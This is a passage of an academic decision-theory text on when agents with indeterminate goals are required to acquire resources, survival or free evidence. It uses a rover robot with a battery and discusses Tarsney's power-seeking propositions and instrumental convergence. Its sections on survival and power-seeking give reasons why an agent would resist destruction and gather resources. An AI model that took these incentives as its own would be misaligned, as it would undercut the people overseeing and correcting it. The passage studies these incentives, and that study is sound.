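The result can fail if U is not convex. Suppose U contains only the plot count and the sample count, S contains (10, 0), (0, 10) and their mixtures, and T contains only (6, 6). Both functions value S at 10 and T at 6. But the expected counts of every lottery in S add up to 10, so no lottery in S has an expected count of at least 6 for both plots and samples. If U also includes the equal average of the two functions, S no longer has the higher value under every function in U, because the average values S at 5 and T at 6.

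Kamala's films show what can go wrong if S is not convex. Suppose w has 3 more dance scenes than fight scenes, x has 1 more, y has 1 fewer and z has 3 fewer. Neither w nor z alone is at least as good as x in both moods. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of w and a one-third chance of z matches x exactly, but Kamala can use it only if she is willing to pick the film at random.

A version with strict inequalities also holds for a finite list of functions. It follows from a theorem by Fan, Glicksberg and Hoffman that appears in Border (2019), *Constrained optima and Lagrangean saddlepoints*. For a convex S and any lottery q, either some lottery in S scores higher than q on every function in the list, or some weighted average of the functions ranks nothing in S above q, but not both. So if every weighted average gives S a strictly higher value than T, each plan in T is strongly dominated by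 a plan in S, and the maximality rule requires acquiring. The free battery meets this condition because, if w is the weight on plots, 14 units of energy are worth 14 times the larger of w and 1 − w, while 10 units are worth 10 times that larger weight.

### Tarsney's two propositions

Tarsney applies the same ideas to decision trees. A tree has choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and chance nodes, where the branch is random with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes, and there are at least three. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice node, which may include randomizing. Each strategy produces a lottery over outcomes, and the option set at any position in the tree is the set of lotteries the agent could produce from there. These sets are convex and compact because the tree is finite and the agent can randomize.

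The agent is certain that it will keep maximizing the same utility function, so it can rank branches by the best lottery each offers. This ranking doesn't depend on its past choices or on which other branches are available. An agent with preferential gaps may have no such fixed ranking.

In Tarsney's first sense of power, one position gives an agent more power than another if its option set contains every option in the other's and at least one more. By Proposition 1, an agent with a randomly generated utility function is more likely than not, but not certain, to choose the more powerful of two such positions. This assumes that the random draw rules out no region of utility functions and gives zero probability to uniform functions, which assign the same utility to every outcome.

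The proof uses a separating hyperplane to find one utility function under which the larger set is strictly better. The same is true of all functions close enough to it, so the draw has a positive chance of selecting such a function. Under the remaining functions, the two sets are equally good, and the agent chooses between them at random. If the larger set were strictly better in 30 percent of draws, for example, the agent would choose it 65 percent of the time.

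Proposition 2 concerns a stronger sense of power, in which the smaller option set lies in the interior of the larger one, so moving a short distance in any direction from any lottery in the smaller set stays inside the larger set. For every non-uniform utility function, the highest available expected utility is then strictly greater in the larger set, so the random agent chooses that set with probability 1. This is because shifting a little probability in the smaller set's best lottery from a lower-utility outcome to a higher-utility one raises the expected utility, and if the shift is small enough, the new lottery is in the larger set.

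Suppose the robot can now produce any lottery in which a sample, a map and a breakdown each have at least a 20 percent chance. A better drill would add a lottery with an 80 percent chance of a sample and a 10 percent chance of each of the others, and all mixtures of it with the old lotteries. A general upgrade would lower the minimum chance of every outcome to 10 percent. The table shows the value of each option set to four utility functions.

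| Utility function | Current robot | Better drill | General upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a sample, 0 otherwise | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 for a map, 0 otherwise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0 for a breakdown, 1 otherwise | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 for every outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both changes enlarge the option set, but the drill does not raise the maximum expected utility for the function that values only maps, because the current robot can already produce the best lottery for that function. The general upgrade meets the condition of Proposition 2 and raises the maximum expected utility for every function except the uniform one.

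Neither proof uses Tarsney's further assumption that the random draw treats all outcomes alike. The proofs establish gains for individual utility functions, and the draw only turns those gains into probabilities of choice. Both results therefore also apply to an agent that has a set of utility functions and will settle on one before it acts. If the set contains no uniform function, the agent must take the general upgrade even under strong dominance.

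The conclusion changes if the agent must commit to a plan while its goals are still indeterminate. Suppose its set of admissible utility functions consists of all non-uniform functions. If one plan scores higher than another on some function, it scores lower on the function with all the utilities reversed, so no plan dominates any other. The agent may then take the upgrade but does not have to, even though the upgrade would be better under each function if that function controlled the later choice. The minimax result does not apply because the set is not convex. The average of a function and its reverse is uniform, so it lies outside the set.

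### Survival, information and general-purpose resources

Tarsney uses the two propositions to support several familiar claims about what agents with different goals would seek. A destroyed agent has only one lottery in its option set, which is whatever happens without it. If the agent could produce the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as large an option set. Survival usually meets the stronger condition too, unless the lottery that follows destruction lies exactly on the boundary of the larger set.

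Tarsney acknowledges that this is somewhat idealized. If the robot's owners would replace it after a crash but not while it sat idle, idleness would not have the same results as destruction. A utility function that counts the replacement's work might then favor the crash.

The argument about information is similar. Suppose a sample is equally likely to be under either of two rocks, and the robot has time to drill under only one. It has a 50 percent chance of finding the sample, and a free scan would raise this to 100 percent. The robot could also ignore the scan and drill under the left rock, which would still give it a 50 percent chance.

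In Tarsney's general version, seeking information leads to a chance node, and each branch from it offers the same actions as before. The lotteries that an action produces on the different branches average to the lottery it would have produced without the information. An agent can therefore still get any of its original lotteries by taking the same action on every branch, so free information never removes an option. Tarsney relates this to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximizer.

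Money, energy and computing power might meet the stronger condition if they make an agent more likely to succeed at anything it tries, though Tarsney calls this connection more tenuous. Every lottery in the interior of the set of all lotteries gives each outcome a nonzero chance, so Proposition 2 does not apply if the agent can already bring about one outcome for certain.

The robot with 10 units of energy can map exactly ten plots for certain, so the battery does not meet the condition. The battery does not raise the best achievable score under a utility function that ranks exactly ten plots highest. It does raise that score under the plot and sample counts, because they always score higher counts higher. Even for the larger option set to include the smaller one, the robot must be able to leave the extra energy unused.

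Tarsney concedes that real options will rarely if ever satisfy either condition, because most choices close off some possibilities. The propositions may still be useful approximations, just as theorems about infinitely repeated games can be informative even though no real game lasts forever.

### Is the result trivial?

Gallow points out that some definitions of power make it valuable automatically. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then more of it is useful. But free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, and we should not conclude from this that superintelligent machines will carry them.

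If power instead means having more options, Gallow doubts that it is always valuable, because a longer menu takes more time to consider and other people may resent whoever has it. This is consistent with the inclusion theorem, which applies only when the larger option set contains the smaller one. If outcomes include the time spent deciding and other people's feelings, the longer menu lacks the shorter one's option of choosing quickly without upsetting anyone, so neither option set contains the other.

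Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve various goals, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and probably fail. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) makes a similar distinction. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

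Thorstad also discusses a related theorem in which power means an agent's expected ability to achieve its goals. Thorstad writes that it is "not surprising" that artificial agents would seek power in this sense. The theorem is equally compatible with an agent that wants to put itself in the best position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

Tarsney accepts that Propositions 1 and 2 are mathematically elementary but replies that they also apply when gaining power is risky. Suppose an agent can either take the weaker position for certain or accept a small risk of a bad outcome for a chance at the stronger one. If the stronger position meets the condition of Proposition 2, every non-uniform function favors the gamble when the risk is small enough, though the threshold varies by function. If the stronger position merely contains the weaker one's options, some functions may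 favor the gamble. No function favors taking a risk to reach the weaker position instead. Tarsney adds that the notion of power Gallow criticizes is relative to an agent's ends, while inclusion and interiority are defined without reference to them.

The reply works better for Proposition 2 than for Proposition 1. A box of birthday candles also adds options, and an agent that valued lit candles would accept some small risk to get it, so Gallow's comparison still applies to inclusion. It does not apply to interiority, because candles do nothing for a robot that values only maps. However, Proposition 2 guarantees only that some positive risk is worth taking under each function. If the battery lies at the bottom of a ravine, the risk of fetching it may be too high under the plot count, the sample count or both.

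## What must hold for a resource to enlarge the option set

Acquiring a resource, such as a battery, does not always enlarge the robot's option set, which contains lotteries over what the robot can bring about. Adding options cannot lower the best achievable score, provided that the old options keep their values and remain available at no extra cost. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state these conditions in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* and warn that a real resource may be irrelevant or expensive, or may bring constraints and risks.

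A resource leaves every old option in place only if the agent can discard or ignore it without loss, holding it closes off no other path, and the utility functions depend on what the agent achieves, not on what it holds. The resource adds something only if the agent can also turn it into outcomes that the utility functions depend on.

### Turning a resource into outcomes

If the battery's plug does not fit the robot, the option set stays the same, and taking the battery is merely permitted. An adapter alone would be just as useless, but the adapter and the battery together provide 4 more units of energy. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) treats technology as a resource of the same kind as the adapter, one that makes it possible to convert other resources.

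What counts as a resource also depends on the surroundings. *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives*, a post about agents that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, points out that money is useless to someone alone in Alpha Centauri. The post also quotes the AI researcher John Wentworth's explanation of why a few things serve so many goals. Only a handful of the nearby things an agent can control affect anything far away, so agents with different distant aims compete for the same handful. In a strategy game, for example, players can create and destroy buildings, but mainly the resource counts matter over long periods.

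A resource can also stop being useful. In a toy example by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, an agent gains a unit of energy by destroying a bit of information in one region, and can use it to change a 0 into a 1 in another. If the agent values only the 1s in the other regions, energy has no further use once every bit there is a 1.

### Free disposal

Free disposal is the ability to discard or ignore a resource without giving anything up, so that having it removes no option. Suppose the battery adds 4 units of energy, but carrying it uses 6 and the robot cannot detach it. The robot then has 8 units to use instead of 10. For every plan it can carry out with 8 units, some plan without the battery yields one more plot and one more sample, so the maximality rule excludes taking the battery. If the robot could drop the battery at once without using energy, picking it up would do no harm.

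Free disposal often fails in practice. Shutting down a large power plant can cost so much that its operators pay customers to take surplus electricity. Economic models of production still commonly assume free disposal. Murty and Russell (2017) explain in *Bad Outputs* that free disposal of both inputs and outputs implies the positive relationship economists observe between them.

The timing of disposal can matter too. In an example by Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg, Alice has 20 units of one good, Bob has 10 units of another, and they have the same preferences. After trading at market prices, Alice has 4 units of her own good and 2 of Bob's. If she discards 10 units before trading, she ends up with 5 units of each good, because hers is scarcer and fetches a higher price. Having 20 units is therefore at least as good for Alice as having 10 only if she can discard the surplus before trading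 starts.

### Closed paths and utilities over holdings

Suppose the battery fits only in the bay that holds the drill. With the battery installed, the robot can map 14 plots but cannot collect any samples, so neither option set contains the other. If the robot can swap the drill back in without loss, it recovers its old options. But free disposal cannot undo every effect of an acquisition. Sienicki and Sienicki mention that acquiring a resource may use up time or provoke a response from others, and discarding the resource later may not undo either effect.

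The remaining condition is that no admissible utility function penalizes holding the resource itself. If one deducts a point for carrying a battery, it ranks mapping ten plots without the battery above mapping the same ten plots with it. Acquiring the battery then removes the option this function ranks higher, even though the robot can still map the plots. The examples below assume that every admissible function depends only on the numbers of plots and samples.

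### A model with free disposal built in

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that resources are "never detrimental" because they can only lead to more freedom of action. This follows from the setup of their model, which divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent assigns some of its resources to each region, which determines the actions it can take there. Unassigned resources stay in its pool. The agent's utility is the sum of its scores for the regions' final states, so the contents of the pool do not affect it.

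Two of their theorems distinguish when acquiring resources is permitted from when it is required. Both concern an agent that does not care about the state of some region and can gather resources there without a net loss. For example, solar panels eventually return the energy used to make them.

- If gathering uses only resources that some optimal strategy leaves idle, then at least one optimal strategy includes gathering.
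- If the gathered resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, then every optimal strategy includes gathering.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove these results for a single utility function. With a set of utility functions, gathering resources without using any up front is compatible with an optimal strategy under every function that is indifferent to the region. Strong dominance requires gathering only if the resources can increase the achievable utility under every function in the set.

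### The robot's plans with and without the battery

In the basic case, the robot can spend each unit of energy on one plot or one sample, or leave it unspent. Its feasible plans are

- without the battery: plots + samples ≤ 10, which allows 66 plans;
- with the battery: plots + samples ≤ 14, which allows 120 plans.

Every plan on the shorter list is also on the longer one. If the split between plots and samples is chosen to maximize a weighted sum of the two, with nonnegative weights that are not both zero, taking the battery raises the best score by 40 percent.

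The battery also helps under many functions that are not weighted sums. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, call a preference monotone if having more of both goods is always better and having more of one is never worse. Their examples include someone who values only one good and someone who wants matched pairs, like left and right shoes. The battery lets the robot add two plots and two samples to any of its old plans, so the robot must take it if all the admissible functions are monotone. This holds even if the robot has to commit to a complete plan while its goals are still indeterminate.

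Osborne and Rubinstein also describe a preference that is not monotone, in which someone has an ideal bundle and prefers bundles closer to it. If the ideal is exactly five plots and five samples, the battery brings no benefit, but it does no harm as long as the robot can leave energy unspent.

### A tool that only helps with sampling

Suppose that instead of the battery, the robot finds a drill bit that halves the energy needed for each sample. With 10 units of energy, it can still map at most 10 plots, but it can now collect up to 20 samples. The table shows the best score for different weights on plots, with the remaining weight on samples.

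| Weight on plots | Without the bit | With the bit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The bit does no harm under any weighting, but it brings no gain when the weight on plots is two-thirds or more. If the robot will settle on a weighting before it divides its energy, taking the bit only weakly dominates leaving it. As with the spare memory card, the robot is then required to take the bit only if the rule uses weak dominance.

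If the robot has to commit to a plan now, the bit helps with most plans that combine mapping and sampling, because the energy it saves on samples can go toward mapping. For example, the bit lets the robot map six plots and take eight samples, (6, 8), which beats (5, 5) on both counts. If the robot can also randomize between plans, the only undominated plan without the bit is to map ten plots and take no samples, (10, 0). Even weak dominance does not rule this plan out, because the bit does not improve it.

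The designers could settle the choice by specifying that a plot is worth at most one and a half samples. This limits the weight on plots to 0.6, so the plan (0, 20) beats (10, 0) by at least 2 under every remaining weighting, and the robot must take the bit.

### How restricting the utility set creates dominance

The fewer functions the utility set contains, the easier it is for all of them to rank two options the same way. The next table shows whether each of three options is at least as good as a guaranteed (5, 5) under every function in the set.

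| Functions in the set | Certain (7, 7) | Fair toss between (14, 0) and (0, 14) | Certain (8, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions of the two counts | No | No | No |
| All non-decreasing functions | Yes | No | No |
| All weighted sums with non-negative weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weighted sums with a weight on plots from 1/3 to 2/3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If every utility function is admissible, one of them ranks exactly five plots and five samples highest, so a larger option set is guaranteed to be at least as good only if it meets the conditions of the inclusion theorem. If only non-decreasing functions are admissible, meaning that the score never falls when a count rises, (7, 7) always scores at least as high as (5, 5). The toss can still score lower than (5, 5), because a function that scores 1 for at least five of each and 0 otherwise gives the toss 0. Weighted sums depend only on the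 average counts, which are 7 and 7 for the toss.

*Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance* (Mosler and Scarsini, 1991) gives a general test for non-decreasing utility functions when some outcomes are unranked. A lottery p is at least as good as a lottery q under all of these functions exactly when we can turn q into p by moving probability only from outcomes to others ranked at least as high. For the robot, neither count may fall in such a move. Going from (5, 5) to a certain (7, 7) passes the test, but going from (5, 5) to the toss fails because each result of the toss lowers one of the counts.

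*Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) gives a decision rule based on this test, the maximality rule with weak dominance. An agent with known probabilities and a partial ranking of outcomes dismisses an option if another is at least as good under every function that respects the ranking, and better under at least one. Strong dominance would be impossible here because the set includes constant functions, which rank all options equally. Jansen and colleagues also let the agent compare the strengths of its preferences, for example by saying that going from no samples to one matters at least as much as going from nine plots to ten. Each such comparison can remove functions from the set, which can make more options dominate others.

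The minimax result extends the test to option sets because an average of non-decreasing functions is also non-decreasing. If S is convex and compact, it is worth at least as much as T under every non-decreasing function exactly when, for each lottery in T, S contains that lottery or an upward shift of it.

Inclusion is therefore no longer necessary, and the robot can sometimes do without free disposal. If accepting the battery obliges it to spend all 14 units, it can no longer carry out (10, 0) or (5, 5), but it can carry out (14, 0) and (7, 7), and every other old plan has a similar replacement. So the robot's best score is no lower than before under any non-decreasing utility function, though someone whose ideal is exactly (5, 5) would still lose.

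### When the gain is uncertain

Acquiring a resource may also be a gamble over how much the agent ends up with. *Stochastic Dominance*, a 2010 chapter of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), defines first-order stochastic dominance for such gambles. Let F(x) and G(x) be the probabilities that two gambles yield at most x. The first gamble dominates the second if

F(x) ≤ G(x) for every x.

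One gamble dominates another when it is at least as likely to exceed any given amount. The chapter proves that this holds exactly when the first gamble has at least as high an expected utility under every non-decreasing function of the amount. If the condition fails at some amount x, the second gamble has the higher expected utility under the function that equals 1 above x and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the robot has 10 units of energy and can try one of two ways of getting 4 more:

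- **Waiting for a delivery:** the robot has a 50 percent chance of ending with 14 units and a 50 percent chance of staying at 10. The average is 12.
- **Climbing into a ravine:** the robot has a 90 percent chance of ending with 14 units and a 10 percent chance of breaking down with none. The average is 12.6.

Waiting dominates keeping the 10 units because it never leaves the robot with less. Climbing gives a higher average but does not dominate keeping them, because it adds a chance of ending with nothing. A utility function that assigns 1 to any positive amount of energy and 0 to none gives climbing an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 1 for keeping the 10 units.

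The test applies even though the robot does not value energy for its own sake. If the robot can leave energy unspent and will know its charge before choosing a plan, more energy never lowers its best score under any function of plots and samples. Taking a gamble that passes the test is therefore at least as good as declining it under all of these functions. If a gamble fails, taking it is worse than declining under some goal of the form "map at least k plots". For example, a robot that only needs to map one plot should stay out of the ravine.

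Smaller utility sets again allow more comparisons. If every admissible function is risk-averse as well as non-decreasing, a certain 12 units is at least as good as the delivery gamble, which has the same average but more risk, even though neither dominates the other in the first-order sense. If the set contains only weighted sums of plots and samples, with non-negative weights that are not both zero, the best achievable score is proportional to the energy available. Climbing, with an average of 12.6 units, then beats staying put with a certain 10 under every function, so the robot must climb if those are its only options.

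## When the agent's later choices also follow the maximality rule

The theorem that extra options cannot lower the best achievable score assumes, for each utility function, that the agent will use that function to make its later choice. If a robot's goals are still indeterminate when it makes that choice at noon, it will instead apply the maximality rule again, which may permit plans that one of its utility functions ranks very low.

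### New options that can leave either count at zero

Suppose the robot is running a stored program that will map eight plots and collect eight samples, a result we call t = (8, 8). In the morning it can install a free override, which would let it switch at noon to one of two other programs, A = (10, 0) or B = (0, 10). Installing the override expands its option set from {t} to {t, A, B}.

The best score in the larger set is 10 on each count, compared with 8 for t alone. If a single utility function were to determine the noon choice, installing the override would be required. But if the robot follows the maximality rule at noon, it may choose any of the three programs, because each is better than each of the others on one count. E-admissibility permits the same three, since A is best by plots, B by samples, and t by the equal average of the two. In the morning, the robot knows only that installing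 the override could leave it with 0, 8 or 10 plots, and likewise for samples. Declining gives it 8 of each. Neither choice is sure to do better on either count, so installing is permitted but no longer required.

The verdict on installing the override can be worse if the robot has some idea of how it will choose at noon. Let a be the probability that it will choose A, and b the probability that it will choose B. If it installs the override, it expects 8 + 2a − 8b plots and 8 + 2b − 8a samples. Installing beats declining on both counts only if a is more than four times b and b is more than four times a, which is impossible. If each probability is less than four times the other, installing is worse on both counts. For example, a robot that picks at random among the three programs expects 6 plots and 6 samples, so the maximality rule excludes installing the override.

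### The battery when the robot stays undecided

With 10 units of energy, the robot may spend everything on plots, everything on samples, or some on each. It could end the day with 0 to 10 of either, or 0 to 14 with the battery. Taking the battery therefore doesn't guarantee more plots or more samples. For example, a robot that takes it might map no plots, while one that leaves it might map ten. So the maximality rule only permits taking the battery, even though every way of spending 10 units yields fewer plots and fewer samples than some way of spending 14.

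Dominance returns if the robot fixes the split of its energy in advance. With an even split, the battery turns (5, 5) into (7, 7). An approximate split is enough if energy is divisible and between 42 and 58 percent of it will go to plots, with or without the battery. The battery then guarantees at least 5.88 of each, while a robot without it can get at most 5.8 of either. If the range is 40 to 60 percent, the battery guarantees only 5.6 of each, and a robot without it could get 6 of one.

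The robot does not even need to know the split, provided that taking the battery will not affect it. With any given split, 14 units produce 40 percent more plots and 40 percent more samples than 10 units would, so both increase unless one task gets no energy. The battery is optional because taking it might change which split the robot chooses, for example from all samples to all plots.

### Good's theorem

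Philosophers have studied the same problem with evidence as the resource. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) starts from Good's 1967 theorem that an expected utility maximizer with precise probabilities never expects to lose by receiving free evidence. Evidence is free if the agent gives up nothing to learn it and learning it leaves the available acts and the utilities of their outcomes unchanged. The murderer's name is not free evidence for someone deciding whether to read a detective novel, because knowing it spoils the book.

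Suppose the agent can find out which of the events E₁, E₂, … is true. Let f(j, k) be the probability of Eₖ multiplied by the expected utility of act j if Eₖ is true. An agent that decides without the evidence must use the same act whichever event is true, so its expected utility is

the maximum over j of [f(j, 1) + f(j, 2) + …].

An agent that learns first can choose a different act for each event, so its expected utility is

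[the maximum over j of f(j, 1)] + [the maximum over j of f(j, 2)] + …

The second amount is at least as large as the first, because the agent can still choose the same act whichever event occurs. It is larger if the evidence might change the agent's choice.

For example, suppose urn X contains ten black marbles and urn Y ten white ones. A fair coin flip determines which urn a marble will come from, and the agent can take a bet that gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Without knowing the urn, the agent should bet, for an expected gain of 1. If it learns the urn first, it will bet on X and refuse on Y, which raises the expected gain to 1.5.

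### The two-urn bet with unknown contents

In the imprecise version of the case, the two urns still hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, but the agent has no idea how the colors are divided between them. The probability of drawing black is exactly one half, since any surplus of black marbles in one urn means an equal shortage in the other, so the bet is still worth 1. But once the agent learns which urn the marble will come from, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet anything from −1 to 3. This widening of a precise probability is called dilation. Refusing the bet is worth 0, so the maximality rule permits both betting and refusing, whichever urn it is.

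Bradley and Steele treat the agent's set of probabilities as a committee whose members share one utility function. Mrs. Black is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr. White is sure they are all in urn Y. The table shows what each member expects from the committee's possible policies. In the last row, the committee pays a small fee δ to avoid learning which urn it is, and then bets.

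| Policy | Mrs. Black | Mr. White |
|---|---|---|
| Learn, then bet only if the urn is X | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Learn, then bet only if the urn is Y | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Learn, then bet either way | 1 | 1 |
| Learn, then refuse either way | 0 | 0 |
| Pay δ not to learn, then bet | 1 − δ | 1 − δ |

By Good's theorem, each member would want to learn if that member alone made the later choice. But the whole committee will make that choice, so it does not follow that both should vote to learn. Mrs. Black has to allow for any of the first four policies, including the one on which she expects to lose 0.5.

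The first three rows have the same structure as A, B and t in the override case. The fourth row also shows that choices that are each permitted when they come up can together form a dominated plan. The committee may refuse the bet if the urn is X and may refuse it if the urn is Y, but both members think that refusing in both cases is worse than betting in both cases.

### Refusing free evidence is never mandatory

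Bradley and Steele assume that the agent is sophisticated, meaning that it predicts its own later choices and treats them as beyond its present control. Their example is Odysseus, who knows that he will jump overboard when he hears the sirens and so orders his crew to tie him to the mast. When the maximality rule permits several later choices, a sophisticated agent cannot predict which one it will make. For each committee member, Bradley and Steele therefore give each present option a set of expected utilities, with one utility for every combination of permitted later choices. One option beats another only if interval dominance holds within every member's evaluations.

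For both Mrs. Black and Mr. White, learning has the values −0.5, 0, 1 and 1.5, and paying the fee δ to avoid learning is worth 1 − δ. For any fee below 1.5, 1 − δ falls between the lowest and highest values of learning, so neither option beats the other. The committee may therefore either learn which urn it is or pay not to.

The agent may always accept free evidence. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the act that any given committee member ranks highest survives the maximality rule, because that member ranks no other act higher. One of the member's values for learning is therefore the value of choosing the member's highest-ranked act after each piece of evidence. By Good's theorem, this is at least as high as the value of not learning, so refusing free evidence cannot beat accepting it. The same argument works for E-admissibility.

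Gamma-maximin does worse. Whichever urn the agent learns about, the lowest value of betting is −1 and the value of refusing is 0, so the agent refuses. Learning is then worth 0, so the agent must pay any fee below 1 to remain ignorant. Bradley and Steele connect this with the independence axiom, which gamma-maximin violates. Suppose an agent prefers p to q, but prefers a mixture of q and r to the same mixture of p and r. If it first finds out whether it will get r, it will choose p whenever it learns that it won't. This gives it the mixture of p and r, which it likes less, so it will pay to choose before finding out.

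Bradley and Steele give up the principle that paying to avoid free evidence is always irrational. They adopt the weaker principle that avoiding free evidence should never be the only permitted choice. Molinari (2023) points out in *Trust the Evidence* that agents with imprecise probabilities then value evidence only in a weaker sense than precise agents do.

### From sets of probabilities to sets of utilities

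This proof covers agents with many probability functions and one utility function. Bradley and Steele say they do not anticipate problems extending it to agents whose utilities are also imprecise. Each committee member would then be a probability function paired with a utility function. The argument carries over, but two conditions need checking.

Getting the evidence must not itself lower utility under any admissible utility function. If a function gives the same outcome a lower score when the agent knows more, Good's theorem does not apply to the members that use that function.

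At least one member must also stay on the committee whatever the agent learns. Suppose a message at noon will tell the robot to care only about plots or only about samples, with equal probability. A robot with the override will choose A or B to match the message, so in the morning it expects (5, 5). Declining the override keeps (8, 8), which is higher on both counts. The earlier result for agents that settle on one function does not cover this robot, because that result assumes that when the override is valued under a given function, the robot will settle on that same function.

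The extension holds even if the set of pairs is not convex and the utility functions have no common scale, because the proof never compares values from different pairs. The robot is a simple case because all its utility functions are paired with the same probabilities.

The argument also applies to resources other than evidence. If option set S contains T, then for any function u, a best option in S under u survives the maximality rule at noon, so the highest value of acquiring under u is at least V(T, u). Declining therefore cannot beat acquiring. Acquiring is required only if, under every function, the worst option the robot might choose from S scores higher than the best it might choose from T. Acquiring is guaranteed to be permitted only if the robot treats every permitted noon choice as possible and assigns no probabilities to those choices. A robot that does assign probabilities may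 have to decline, as the override shows.

Molinari suggests another way to compare sets of later choices. One set beats another if every option in the losing set is worse than some option in the winning set, and every option in the winning set is better than some option in the losing set. This test gives the same result for the override as before, because nothing is better than t.

The battery is different. If a plot is worth between half as much and twice as much as a sample, as in the designers' instructions considered earlier, Molinari's test requires taking the battery. This is because every plan for 10 units is worse than some plan for 14, and every plan that uses all 14 is better than some plan for 10. For example, (14, 0) is better than (10, 0). Interval dominance does not require taking the battery, because the robot might choose (14, 0) with it when it would have chosen (0, 10) without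 it, which is a loss if a sample is worth two plots. Leaving out that comparison, as Molinari's test does, seems reasonable if the battery will not affect how the robot splits its energy, but not if it might. If the utility functions that count only plots and only samples are both admissible, even Molinari's test permits taking the battery but does not require it, since (0, 14) maps no more plots than any plan without the battery.

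### Models of choice between menus

Later economists added indecision to the two-stage choices that Kreps studied. Indecision makes larger menus more attractive in some of their models but not in others, depending largely on whether it will end before the second choice.

Koida (2018), in *Indecisiveness, preference for flexibility, and a unique subjective state space*, gives the example of someone who cannot decide between sunscreen and an umbrella but will find the choice easy once they know the weather. Koida assumes that adding an item strictly improves a menu exactly when no item already on it, and no mixture of those items, is at least as good as the new one under every utility function. An agent that satisfies this assumption always has a preference for flexibility, and it must install the override because nothing already available is at least as good as either A or B under every utility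 function.

Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, start from the rule of thumb "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." They show that, under standard independence and continuity assumptions, an agent that follows this rule and is even slightly indecisive must have a preference for flexibility across all menus. For this agent, installing the override is never ruled out, and it cannot prefer a smaller menu as a means of self-control.

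An agent that expects to be just as undecided later may prefer a smaller menu. Suppose it rules out the dominated items on each menu and judges the menu by the worst item that remains, since it might pick that one. A robot that reasons this way must decline the override, because the worst remaining program with the override scores 0 under either count, while without the override the robot is sure of 8. The robot is indifferent to the battery, because its worst result under either count is 0 with or without the battery.

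These agents all have a complete ranking of menus, so they do not apply the maximality rule in the morning. If nobody will give the robot a rate of exchange by noon, it is more realistic to assume that its indecision will last. But always expecting the worst permitted choice is very pessimistic, and a robot with no view about its noon choice has no reason to expect the worst.

### Choosing a whole plan

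A sophisticated robot treats its noon choice almost as if another robot were going to make it. A resolute agent instead chooses a complete plan at the start and carries it out. A resolute robot is again required to take the battery, because it compares complete plans. A resolute committee never pays to avoid learning about the urns, because learning and then betting either way is worth 1 to both members, while paying the fee is worth only 1 − δ. But the override is still only permitted, because declining it leads to t and no plan with the override beats t.

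Ye uses resolute choice in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* to defend the value of evidence more generally. Without a forecast, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has two plans, to carry it or to leave it. A forecast adds two more, to carry it only if rain is predicted or only if rain is not predicted. A more reliable forecast adds further options. For example, someone with a forecast that is right 90 percent of the time can carry the umbrella with probability 7/8 when rain is predicted and 1/8 when it is not, which gives the same results as following a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time. No way of using the 80 percent forecast gives the same results as following the 90 percent one.

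Ye concludes that a resolute agent never does worse by choosing the more informative of two free experiments. The argument covers theories that only sort options into permitted and forbidden, provided that an option permitted on one menu is also permitted on any smaller menu that contains it. The maximality rule meets this condition because removing options cannot add one that is better under every admissible utility function.

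According to Ye, sophisticated choice is the dominant view in the literature on the value of evidence, mainly because resolute agents must sometimes act against their later preferences. This objection is weak against a robot that follows the maximality rule, as long as its utility set stays the same and all the functions share the same probabilities. If an undominated plan included a dominated choice at some point the robot might reach, replacing that choice would improve the whole plan on every function, so the plan would have been dominated after all. The harder problem is that at noon the robot doesn't prefer the program it planned to the other permitted ones. It needs some other reason to stick to the plan, or a mechanism that makes it do so.

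### Binding the later choice

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to bind themselves. In their example, they share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth ranks anchovy below both and Lorell ranks it above both. So Wentworth vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both could gain from a contract under which each gives up that veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, the only effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom.

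They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, and that only an agent equivalent to a utility maximizer has nothing to gain from such contracts. They acknowledge gaps in the argument. For example, if the two parties disagree about which exchanges will be on offer, there may be no probabilities that both would accept.

Suppose the robot binds itself to maximize a weighted sum with weight w on plots. A single function then determines the noon choice, and under that function the robot must take the battery whatever the weight. The override has more value than t only if w is above 0.8 or below 0.2. For weights in between, the robot will stay with t, so installing the override makes no difference and is permitted but not required.

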